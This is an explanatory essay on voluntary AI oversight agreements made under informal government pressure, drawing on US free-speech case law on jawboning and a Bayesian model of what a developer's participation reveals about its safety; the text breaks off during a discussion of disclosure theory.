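# Voluntary AI oversight under informal government pressure, and what taking part reveals

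## What voluntary oversight and informal pressure are

Voluntary oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means outside scrutiny of a developer, or promises about its conduct, that the law does not require. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are subject to a good deal of it. Since 2023, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries have asked these companies to sign pledges, follow codes of practice and let official testers examine new models before public release.

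The companies may formally refuse, but the request comes from people who also write laws, award contracts and open investigations, and who can make refusal unpleasant. Informal pressure means official efforts to change a company's conduct without using a formal legal power, from private requests to threats. Americans call it jawboning when it works through officials' speech. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, describes the aim as getting companies to do what officials "either cannot or do not want to compel them" to do.

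Informal pressure affects how much a developer's decision to sign a voluntary oversight agreement reveals about it. A developer that opens its models to inspectors when it could have declined without penalty gives the public some reason to think well of it. If it signed to keep a defence contract, the signature is much weaker evidence, although the inspection may do just as much good.

### Pledges, codes and testing agreements

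A public pledge is a statement by one or more companies of what they will do. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) signed one with President Trump at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

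A company that makes a voluntary pledge can still change its mind, and mostly risks embarrassment if it does. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of Google, which dropped its commitment to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists AI developers' ability to revise their promises unilaterally among the weaknesses of those promises. Still, a pledge can create legal risk for the company that made it. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, as Wildeford points out, so a promise that most of an industry keeps may become the standard for the rest. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure the commitments match what they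 tell Congress and regulators.

Outsiders can check the public parts of a pledge, such as the publication of a safety policy, but not a company's internal controls. The six signatories promised to have those controls audited, but each company hires its own auditors. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditors but no deadline for finishing the audits.

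A code of practice is more detailed. It sets out measures that a signatory accepts as a package, and a public body usually writes or helps write it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes a Canadian code for developers and managers of generative AI that covers accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness. A developer that signs a code gives up the choice of what to promise. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, similarly called environmental schemes with government-written standards "take-it-or-leave-it options for firms".

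Who can check compliance varies from code to code, even between codes with the same name. Börkey and Lévêque compared the Canadian and French versions of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own environmental programme. In Canada, a team of four that included two people from outside the industry assessed each plant, while French companies reported on themselves. Some codes also have a law behind them. CELE's *Jawboning and lawboning* argues that online platforms accepted European codes on matters such as disinformation because they feared the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, and that they now stay in because they fear its enforcement.

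Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body or another outsider evaluate a model, often before launch. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* cites the British government's arrangement with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which gave the body now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) access to their most advanced models before release. Its American counterpart is a centre in the Commerce Department, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026. Neither body can legally compel a test. Such an agreement is more demanding for a developer than a pledge, because it exposes a product the company has not yet announced, and a government may learn of a dangerous flaw in it.

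The tester sees the model up close, but the public may see almost nothing. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is also unclear how independent the American testing centre is of the politicians who apply the pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes its staff reporting informally to a White House office.

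### From invitation to threat

In an invented example of how pressure rises, a developer called Larkfield is about to launch a new model in a country whose technology ministry runs a testing programme.

The ministry starts by inviting eight developers to let it examine their next models. One of them, Larkfield, can decline privately by letter. The other seven accept, and the minister then turns to public naming, listing the seven at a press conference and adding that the government looks forward to hearing from Larkfield. Journalists then begin to ask what Larkfield has to hide.

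The next step is a private request. An official telephones Larkfield's head of policy and asks for two weeks with the model before launch. The official mentions no penalty, though both of them know that the same ministry approves data centres. At their next meeting, the official hints that a licensing bill is ready, but that parliament might not need it if the voluntary programme covered every company. The official adds that the defence ministry prefers to buy from companies that take part. If Larkfield still refuses, the minister can explicitly threaten to cancel its existing contract unless it hands over the model by Friday.

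Under US free speech law, pressure becomes coercion once it reasonably conveys a threat of government punishment for refusal, so even a hint from an official may count as coercion.

In practice, officials skip steps and return to earlier ones. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, sorted 92 events from 2021 that a US district court described in a case about the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies. They included 51 emails, 14 meetings, two telephone calls and 23 public announcements of various kinds. A White House aide sent Facebook an angry email two days before President Biden said publicly that the platforms were "killing people", and company officials later sent private messages hoping to repair relations. Critics have called the court's account misleading, and the Supreme Court's majority found the record inadequate, so the exact proportions deserve little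 weight. Still, Álvarez Ugarte seems right to draw the more modest inference that when officials single out a company in public, private conversations are probably going on as well.

Officials sometimes pressure a company to do something they have no power to order. CELE explains this pressure as bluff, blackmail or domination. A bluffing official claims a power that the office lacks. In blackmail, the power is real but exists for another purpose, as when Mississippi's attorney general threatened to prosecute Google over unrelated offences as part of an entertainment industry campaign against pirated material. Domination requires no threat, because the company depends on the government in so many ways that it tries to stay on good terms. Larkfield's data centres are an example. In broadcasting, "regulation by raised eyebrow" means that a regulator signals displeasure and firms that depend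 on its goodwill comply without an order. Bluff and blackmail are fairly easy to condemn, but domination is harder because governments and companies have to talk to each other, and a rule against every conversation that might influence a company would forbid many useful ones.

### Why officials ask and why companies agree

The most obvious reason for a government to prefer informal pressure to law is speed. A minister can phone a company this afternoon, while passing a law may take years and give its opponents many chances to stop it.

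Officials sometimes use informal pressure because they lack the authority or the votes to require a change. Katie Harbath and Matt Perault, who worked on public policy at Facebook, describe an example in an essay for the Knight Institute (2023). A senator's office wanted to stop political campaigns from uploading their own voter data to target advertisements. The staff knew the Senate would never pass a ban, because so many campaigns used the tool, and told Harbath they would press the companies instead. Facebook kept the tool, but it and other platforms sharply reduced the targeting options for political advertisers. Harbath and Perault object to this method even when the result is good, because a measure that cannot pass may have too little public support.

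Officials may also not know what to require. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended threats as a way to govern a rapidly changing industry where the facts are still unclear, but thought them much harder to justify in a settled one. AI fits the first description very well. Wildeford adds that a voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before a law requires it, and points to the airlines, whose own safety standards later formed the basis of US aviation rules. Brito (2014), replying to Wu, attacked policymaking through unenforceable threats and noted that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid review.

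Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone learns from the informal period. If officials publish what they asked for and what the tests found, legislators can write a better law afterwards. Only the government and the companies learn from an unpublished testing framework, which weakens the case for waiting to legislate. Wildeford also worries that AI may advance faster than voluntary standards can become law.

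Goodwill matters more to companies than an outsider might expect. Harbath and Perault write that after the 2016 US election Facebook was unpopular and wanted to prove itself responsible and "to be liked again", which made officials' demands more persuasive. Companies also take part to gain influence. The September 2026 accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law, and a company that helped shape the accord is well placed to shape that law.

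Firms may also volunteer because they fear stricter rules. At hearings in 2017, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the social media platforms to "do something about it, or we will". Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled firms facing stricter disclosure rules and found that they "voluntarily" disclose more, mostly just enough to deter the rules. In many cases, deterring the rules requires some firms to disclose more than others, which tempts each firm to leave the extra disclosure to its rivals. If AI developers reason the same way, the content of a pledge reflects what it takes to hold off a law and reveals little about how much safety the signatories would choose on their own.

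Whether a company gives in to government pressure depends on how much it would lose by complying, as well as by refusing. Lakier contrasts radio stations, which can stop playing a song at almost no loss, with the steel companies that President Kennedy pressed in the early 1960s to hold down their prices. Kennedy threatened antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts, and the companies gave in, but less than a year later they had all raised prices again. An AI developer would similarly lose little by signing a general pledge, but more by postponing a profitable launch. Technology companies have resisted when they had enough to lose by complying. According to Harbath and Perault, they largely refused to weaken encryption despite repeated public and private demands.

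### Joining and improving

Suppose an insurer offers its customers a free course in careful driving. In the year before the course, the drivers who went on to take it had six accidents per hundred people, and the others had ten. In the year after, those who took it had five per hundred, and the others still had ten. Most of the gap in the second year is a selection effect, a difference between participants and non-participants that existed beforehand and affected who joined. In this case, careful drivers were more likely to sign up. The fall from six to five looks like a treatment effect, a change caused by participation itself. Better weather or safer roads probably do not explain the fall, because the other drivers' accident rate did not change.

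If a car insurer doubles the premium of drivers who skip a safety course, nearly all of them will attend, including the reckless ones, so attendance no longer shows that a driver is careful. The course may still prevent accidents, perhaps more than it did without the penalty, because the drivers with the most to learn now attend. Government pressure on AI developers can likewise make participation in voluntary oversight less informative but more useful. The two effects are harder to separate in AI, because there are only a few developers to compare and no record as simple as a count of accidents.

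Three questions therefore apply to every case.

1. What would refusal have cost? Pending bills, government contracts and public criticism give some indication, but if most pressure is private, the visible part is a minimum.
2. Who joined? The answer has to include the companies that officials invited and that stayed out, and what the joiners were already doing before they signed.
3. What did joining let outsiders learn? A signature shows only that a company was willing to sign. An auditor's published report can show whether its controls work, while a test result that stays with the government informs the government alone.

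## When official persuasion becomes coercion: broadcasting and the US courts

In 1975 the American television networks accepted a "voluntary" programming rule under pressure from the agency that licensed their stations. Writers and producers sued, and the trial brought out internal memos and sworn testimony from officials and companies, a fuller record than informal pressure usually leaves. The Supreme Court had set a limit on informal government pressure twelve years earlier, in a case about paperback books, and American courts are still working out where that limit lies.

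### The family viewing hour

In June 1974 a House of Representatives committee told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from televised violence and obscenity. Section 326 of the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programmes, and the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, thought his staff's proposals for formal action raised serious problems under that section and under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He chose instead to do something "more quick and more dramatic", as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounted in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976).

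Wiley's suggestions carried weight because of the licensing system. A station needed an FCC licence to broadcast, and the FCC could renew the licence only if renewal was in the "public interest". The networks owned some stations and relied on many others to carry their programmes. Wiley's staff had worked out that the FCC could use licensing to discourage programmes it could not ban. If it described them as contrary to the public interest, stations would expect trouble at renewal for showing them.

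The campaign took five meetings, three speeches and several telephone calls. In the first speech, Wiley told Illinois broadcasters that if self-regulation failed, government action might be required "whether you like it or whether I like it". On 22 November he asked the presidents of ABC, CBS and NBC to move programmes unsuitable for children to later in the evening. Arthur Taylor of CBS wanted a rule for the whole industry, because independent stations could pick up whatever the networks dropped. Wiley replied that the FCC might add questions about sex and violence to the licence renewal forms. NBC executive David Adams described this in a memo as "some not very veiled threats".

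Wiley did not always mean to threaten the networks. In December the *New York Times* reported that he might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Wiley telephoned NBC's president to say that the story was wrong, but in the same call he said that the FCC would open an inquiry if it could not reach an agreement with the networks. The court concluded that he had called to disavow the threats but had repeated them "as a friend, not as a foe".

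The networks had different concerns. NBC already opened its evenings with family programmes but did not want to promise publicly to continue, in case tastes changed. Adams changed his position within a week of the November meeting, writing that a common approach by all three networks would be better for NBC than "driving the matter to regulatory action". CBS was more worried about competitors. It had once improved its children's programmes, and the children had switched to independent stations showing the programmes CBS had dropped. CBS therefore made its support conditional on a change to the Television Code of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's rulebook.

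CBS also took care over how its plan would look. It addressed its first drafts of a letter announcing the plan to Wiley. From the day the *Times* story ran, it addressed the drafts to the chairman of the NAB's code board instead, which made the plan look like self-regulation. The court could not establish that the story caused the switch but called the coincidence "striking".

ABC and NBC announced their own versions in January 1975, and the NAB announced the policy in April. Stations that followed the code would not show entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" in the first hour of network prime time or the hour before it, and would warn viewers about any exceptions. The public had no part in the negotiations. Former FCC commissioner Nicholas Johnson asked Wiley to let citizens' groups observe the meetings, but Wiley said that would serve no useful purpose.

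For NBC, then, joining mostly meant promising to keep doing what it already did. An outsider comparing its schedule before and after would have seen little change and might have missed the pressure.

### The Writers Guild rulings

The Writers Guild and Tandem Productions, the company behind the comedy *All in the Family*, sued the FCC, the networks and the NAB. In November 1976 Judge Warren Ferguson ruled largely in the plaintiffs' favour. He held that officials may suggest programming policies and broadcasters may adopt them, but that an official who uses threats to persuade broadcasters violates the First Amendment. He also found that the FCC had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, by making policy without giving the public notice or a chance to comment.

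Ferguson found that the networks had also violated the First Amendment, by giving up their independent judgement and becoming "surrogates in the enforcement of government policy". They could owe damages, while sovereign immunity protected the government from paying any. He allowed broadcasters to keep the family hour if they chose it for themselves, and he refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back to its earlier slot.

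The defendants argued that the industry would have acted anyway. At a meeting of the NAB's code board a week before Wiley's first speech, one member had thrown a briefcase full of viewers' complaints onto the table. Ferguson was unconvinced, because the member had proposed no specific amendment and the networks had reacted coolly. CBS executives' arguments for the plan also counted against the defendants. When they presented it to their chairman and to the code board, they talked about satisfying Congress and heading off government censorship, and hardly mentioned protecting children.

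Three years after the ruling, in 1979, the Ninth Circuit vacated it in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.*, without deciding whether Wiley had broken the law. The appeals court held that the FCC should consider the complaints first, under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, which lets a specialist agency examine an issue before a court rules on it. Ferguson had thought the FCC too biased to judge complaints about its own conduct, but the appeals court expected it to be more candid in its own proceeding than in a lawsuit where it had to defend itself.

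The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that regulation by raised eyebrow was commonplace and could sometimes amount to official action, but found the line between legitimate regulation and harassment "exceedingly vague". The judges observed that people tend to praise jawboning as leadership when they like the result and condemn it when they do not. The papers of James Quello, an FCC commissioner at the time, contain a defence of the practice. According to this defence, the public was dissatisfied, the FCC passed this on, and an industry could properly respond voluntarily, even partly "to avert formal restrictions". That fairly describes many useful conversations between regulators and companies, but it omits the renewal forms.

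Ferguson's findings are still the best evidence of what happened in 1974 and 1975. As law, his ruling binds nobody.

### Bantam Books and the meaning of "voluntary"

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban books or fine anyone. It sent Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale distributor, at least 35 notices on official stationery listing publications it considered objectionable for readers under 18, among them the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*. In the notices, the commission thanked Silverstein in advance for cooperating, usually mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and told the firm that the police had the list too. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. By then, it had usually pulled the books from the shops and returned them to the publishers.

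The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Silverstein was "free" to ignore a notice in the sense that doing so broke no law, but the Court accepted the finding that his compliance "was not voluntary", because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". An agency with no power to punish could therefore still coerce if it could plausibly get others to act against the target.

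The Court also explained why the publishers should be able to sue even though the notices went to Silverstein. A distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court, while the publisher may lose its whole investment in a book. This reasoning helps when a company carries other people's speech, but it helps less with AI, where the developer under pressure is often the only party with an obvious injury and the one that most needs the government's goodwill.

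### NRA v. Vullo and the four factors

The modern statement of the test comes from a dispute about insurance. Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members, some of which violated state law. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA's complaint, she told them that the department would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she wrote to insurers and banks, urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

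The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the letters even-handed and the meeting ordinary enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). It held that a plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. The appeals court had erred by judging each event separately. An offer of leniency can be coercive, just as a threat can, and the NRA's real violations did not excuse Vullo, because an official may not enforce even a valid law to punish someone's views.

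To tell persuasion from coercion, many lower courts use four factors, and the Supreme Court endorsed them as a useful but incomplete guide:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor decides a case. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer asked to give a ministry two weeks with a new model, were American. The first call would look like persuasion because the official was polite and mentioned no penalty, even though the same ministry approves data centres. The later remark that the defence ministry prefers to buy from participants would suggest that refusing has adverse consequences. A court would then interpret the call in light of that remark, as the Supreme Court interpreted Vullo's letters in light of the meeting with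 Lloyd's.

Lawyers disagree about how much pressure counts as coercion. Before *Vullo*, some courts looked mainly at what the official intended, while others required serious pressure. The Ninth Circuit, for example, asked in 2023 whether threats "overwhelm the private party". Lakier argues that *Vullo* rejects the requirement of serious pressure: officials may never use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the penalty and whether or not the attempt works. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, accepts that the insurers could have absorbed the penalties but suspects that the degree of pressure may still matter. Lakier has the better reading of the test, which requires a threat but sets no minimum size for it. But the only lower court the Supreme Court overruled by name was the one whose decision it was reviewing, and judges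 who prefer the stricter approach still have room to use it.

A plaintiff who wins unanimously in the Supreme Court may still get no remedy. The Second Circuit had also found that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law, and the Supreme Court left it free to reconsider that question. The Second Circuit dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, according to a report listed in Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

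### Murthy v. Missouri and the difficulty of tracing a decision

A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided a much larger jawboning case without ruling on whether officials had coerced anyone. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to suppress posts, many of them about COVID-19. Lower courts had ordered officials to stop. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order would remedy.

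The plaintiffs could show that officials had pressed the platforms and that the platforms had removed posts, but they had trouble showing that the pressure caused the removals. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate medical claims, had started doing so before many of the conversations in question, and sometimes refused officials' requests. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that such pressure was likely to harm them again, and by then most of the contacts had ended. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one of the users had shown enough.

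The result fits poorly with Lakier's reading of *Vullo*. If an attempt at coercion is unconstitutional even when it fails, an official can break the rule and nobody can sue, because nobody can prove that the attempt changed anything. Lakier also thinks the COVID-era campaign was less effective than some earlier ones, so part of the difficulty in *Murthy* may have been that the platforms made many of the decisions themselves.

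Ferguson could trace the family hour to Wiley because he had the companies' memos and their executives' testimony. NBC's schedule alone would not have proved the connection. AI developers pose the same problem, since most of them already test their models and publish safety policies. A developer that agrees to a government request may have been planning to do the same thing anyway, and only its internal records are likely to show whether it was.

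*The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (Bambauer, 2024) proposes a more explicit test, under which courts would consider the threat, the official's authority to make it and the official's power to carry it out. This would focus attention on the most dangerous cases, but courts would still have to decide causation.

### Brendan Carr and Jimmy Kimmel

In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts a late-night show on ABC, discussed the killing of conservative activist Charlie Kirk in a monologue. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, said on a podcast that companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC: "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Within hours Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many ABC affiliates, said they would stop carrying the show, and ABC suspended it. Kimmel was back on ABC in less than a week, and on the Nexstar and Sinclair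 stations a few days later.

On the four factors, this looks worse than the family hour. Carr led the agency that licenses the stations and spoke publicly of consequences in the language of a threat. Nexstar also needed FCC approval for a large merger. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and usually an administration ally, compared Carr to a "mafioso" visiting a bar, according to AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*. Carr denies making threats, according to Feedbagel's summary, *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act would allow lawsuits over alleged government coercion*. Nexstar said it decided alone, without talking to the FCC, and many viewers were angry with Kimmel anyway. The question of causation in *Murthy* would therefore arise here too, although the timing is strong evidence against the companies' account.

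Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, calls the episode a natural experiment. Legal remedies were weak even against a flagrant and public threat, and the outcome depended on whether companies refused to comply. Reid calls such refusal "jawbreaking". The Technology Policy Institute, in *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff*, urges broadcasters to challenge the FCC's broad licensing discretion now instead of waiting for it to act on a threat. That may be good legal advice, but a company awaiting FCC approval of a merger has obvious reasons to let another company bring the first challenge.

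### The JAWBONE Act

Cruz and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act, or JAWBONE Act, in June 2026. The bill would let people sue federal agencies and officials for coercing or trying to coerce companies over protected speech. It covers social media platforms, broadcasters and providers of AI systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) that plaintiffs could win compensation but not punitive damages, and that officials would have to use a portal to report their communications about platforms' content decisions.

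Several provisions of the JAWBONE Act address problems from the court cases. Reason noted in *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) that the right to sue would not depend on whether the censorship succeeded. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, the sponsors complain that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office and that private communications are hard to uncover. Damages would help with the first problem, because a claim for past harm does not lapse when the threat ends, and the portal would help with the second. But Congress cannot waive the constitutional requirement of an injury, so someone unharmed by a failed threat might still have trouble getting into court.

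The bill, S. 4749, also states that not all government communication with a platform is coercive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the bill for "preserving space for legitimate and restrained government engagement" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026). Neither chamber had voted on it by mid-June 2026, shortly after its introduction.

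### What the cases leave open for AI

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* limit what officials may do to suppress or punish speech, but they do not forbid officials to pressure companies about other things, such as steel prices or the strength of a bridge. Whether the cases protect an AI developer therefore depends partly on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

Courts have not settled whether AI models and their output are protected speech. Federal appeals courts held around 2000 that computer code can be protected speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, by contrast counts AI developers among those whose First Amendment rights the JAWBONE Act would protect.

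The answer may well depend on the request. An official who presses a developer to change how its model talks about an election is doing something close to what Rhode Island did. If the official wants a release postponed because the model can break into computer systems, the concern is what the software does. A request to let testers examine the model before launch does not suppress anything by itself, but it is harder to defend if the official makes the developer wait for the results before launching.

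*Vullo* offers developers some protection even if models are not speech. Vullo argued that the department had only regulated business relationships, but the Supreme Court said this made no difference if the aim was to punish the NRA's advocacy. Similarly, an official may not take away a developer's contract to punish its executives for criticising the government. The motive behind the government's 2026 actions toward Anthropic and OpenAI therefore matters legally.

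A developer might instead argue that an agency had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, a claim that does not depend on speech being involved. But the Act generally lets courts review only "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision, an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A phone call asking for early access to a model seems to fail both tests, because the official can say that the agency has decided nothing and the developer breaks no law by refusing. The Act does not cover the president, so a request from the Oval Office is even harder to challenge under it.

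The FCC used a similar defence in the *Writers Guild* case. It said that it had done nothing beyond sending Congress a report, and that Wiley's speeches expressed one commissioner's views. Ferguson looked at the whole campaign and found agency action anyway. He also held that the constitutional claims could go ahead without a final order. A modern court might do the same for a developer with a speech claim, but a developer whose only complaint is that officials pushed it into a testing programme may have no case under the First Amendment or the Act.

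### Wu and Bambauer on governing by threat

Wu does not regard this gap in the law as a fault. He defends threats in fast-changing industries, though not in settled ones, and objects to treating them as a symptom of a broken rule-making process. His best argument is that a binding rule written too early is likely to lock in the wrong requirement, while an agency can change or drop a threat as it learns more. But an informal arrangement can also become difficult to change. Companies build their products around whatever first satisfied the regulator, and the regulator, having avoided a crisis, has little reason to write a binding rule later.

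In *Against Jawboning*, Bambauer argues that official threats against internet companies are troubling both constitutionally and as a way of making policy. Companies that carry other people's speech are especially easy to pressure, and the threats are often at the edge of officials' legal authority or beyond it. Bambauer's strongest point is that limits on government power mean little if an official can get the same result with a telephone call. Bambauer proposes setting legal limits, increasing transparency, damaging the reputations of officials who jawbone, and openly calling the practice illegitimate.

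The usual reply is that elected officials have to be able to argue with powerful companies. Lakier quotes the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who thinks it would be "perverse and undemocratic" if politicians could no longer voice the policies they ran on once they won office. This is a good reason to protect even harsh criticism, but not Wiley's renewal forms or Vullo's offer to Lloyd's.

Wu and Bambauer disagree less than they first appear to. Bambauer concludes that whether informal pressure is legitimate should depend on how far underlying constitutional limits restrict the government's power in that area. The family hour fails both writers' standards, because television was a settled industry by 1974 and the FCC had no power to censor programmes. A demand that AI models change their political answers might meet Wu's standard, because the industry is moving fast, but would fail Bambauer's.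 A request to test a model for dangerous abilities before launch does better on both, because the facts are uncertain and Congress could probably require such tests by law.

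## What joining can reveal about safety: a model with numbers

Someone deciding how far to trust an AI developer needs to know whether developers that joined a voluntary programme are safer than those that refused, as well as whether officials broke the law in pressing them to join. Any difference in safety depends on why each developer joined or refused, as a small model with invented numbers shows.

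Suppose a government invites developers to let official testers examine their new models before release. Some developers are safe and the rest are unsafe. Each developer knows which it is, but the public does not.

### When a developer joins

Joining brings a benefit, b, such as a better reputation or technical help from the testers. It also has a cost, c. Refusing brings a penalty, p, which might be a lost contract or a hostile press conference. A developer ends up with b − c if it joins and −p if it refuses, so it joins when

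b + p ≥ c.

Scrutiny usually costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one. Suppose preparing a model for testers costs $1 million and, if they find a serious flaw, postponing the launch costs another $10 million. If testers find serious flaws in 10% of safe developers' models and 50% of unsafe developers' models, the expected cost of joining is $2 million for a safe developer (1 + 0.1 × 10) and $6 million for an unsafe one (1 + 0.5 × 10).

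With a benefit of 3 and no penalty for refusing, every safe developer joins and every unsafe one stays out. Economists call this outcome separating, because the two types reveal themselves by choosing differently. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's work on education in the 1970s. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) summarises his argument that talented workers get more education than others to show employers that they are talented. Once the penalty reaches 3, unsafe developers join as well. This outcome is called pooling, and being on the list of participants is then no evidence of whether a developer is safe.

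Pressure can also make joining more informative. If the benefit is only 1, neither type joins without a penalty, and the public learns nothing. With any penalty from 1 up to just under 5, only the safe developers join. A government that presses gently may therefore learn more than one that does not press at all, but to set a penalty in that range it would have to know roughly how much each type stands to lose from scrutiny.

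The quality of the tests also matters. If the testers are so hurried that they find serious flaws in only 10% of models from either type, every company loses 2 by joining and gains 3, so both types join and joining doesn't reveal which type a company is. A vague pledge has the same problem, since it burdens a reckless company no more than a careful one.

### A worked example with 200 developers

Developers of the same type also differ. Some safe ones refuse to join because they guard their trade secrets closely, and some unsafe ones join because they badly want the government's goodwill. The model puts 100 safe and 100 unsafe developers in three situations. That is far more developers than exist at the frontier, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

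| | No pressure | Pressure | Joining for reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developers that join | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Unsafe developers that join | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Safe share of joiners | 67% | 51% | 38% |
| Safe share of refusers | 25% | 33% | 58% |

The percentages come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a developer is safe once we know that it joined:

P(safe | joined) = P(joined | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(joined).

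In the model, 100 of the 200 developers are safe. Without pressure, 120 developers join, 80 of them safe, so a developer that joins has a 67% chance of being safe. Under pressure, 185 join, 95 of them safe, and the chance falls to 51%. Since the chance is 50% before we know who joined, joining under pressure is almost no evidence of safety.

Refusing also becomes weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe. Without pressure, 20 safe and 60 unsafe developers refuse, so 25% of refusers are safe. Under pressure, only 5 safe and 10 unsafe developers refuse, and the safe share rises to 33%. Guessing that every joiner is safe and every refuser unsafe would correctly classify 140 of the 200 developers without pressure but only 105 with it, compared with about 100 for random guessing.

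These results depend on how many developers were safe to begin with. If only 40 of the 200 were safe and the two types joined at the same rates as in the no-pressure case, 32 safe and 64 unsafe developers would join, so only a third of joiners would be safe. Learning that a developer had joined would still double the odds that it was safe, from 1:4 to 1:2, but the public should not treat joining as proof of safety.

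But pressure also brings 50 more unsafe developers under scrutiny. If testing leads one in five unsafe participants to fix a serious problem, 8 do so without pressure and 18 do so with it. A government that mainly wants to prevent accidents might well accept the weaker signal in exchange for these extra fixes. A hospital choosing a supplier benefits less, because it can no longer use the list of participants to tell safe developers from unsafe ones, although the average product may be a little safer.

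Outsiders often do not know how hard officials pressed. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer whose head of policy received a call from a ministry, appears on the list of participants. A newspaper reader who does not know about the call and assumes Larkfield joined freely would put the chance that Larkfield is safe at 67%, but given the call, the right figure is 51%. If the reader thinks private pressure is as likely as not, Bayes' rule gives 57%. A signature is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of safety whenever there is reason to suspect private pressure, even without proof.

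Joining can even be evidence that a developer is unsafe. In the table's last column, developers join mainly to improve their reputations, and the testing is too light to expose much. Most safe developers already have good reputations and do not join, while unsafe developers have more to gain. Only 30 of the 80 joiners are safe, compared with 70 of the 120 refusers. Pressure that made everyone join would raise the safe share of joiners to 50%, so it would at least stop the public from trusting the wrong companies. Nobody could tell which of the three situations applied from a list of joiners without separate evidence about how safe the developers are.

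### Why silence can be bad news

Published test results reveal more than a list of participants does, and economists have a theory about who would publish them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a monopolist who sells closed boxes of up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

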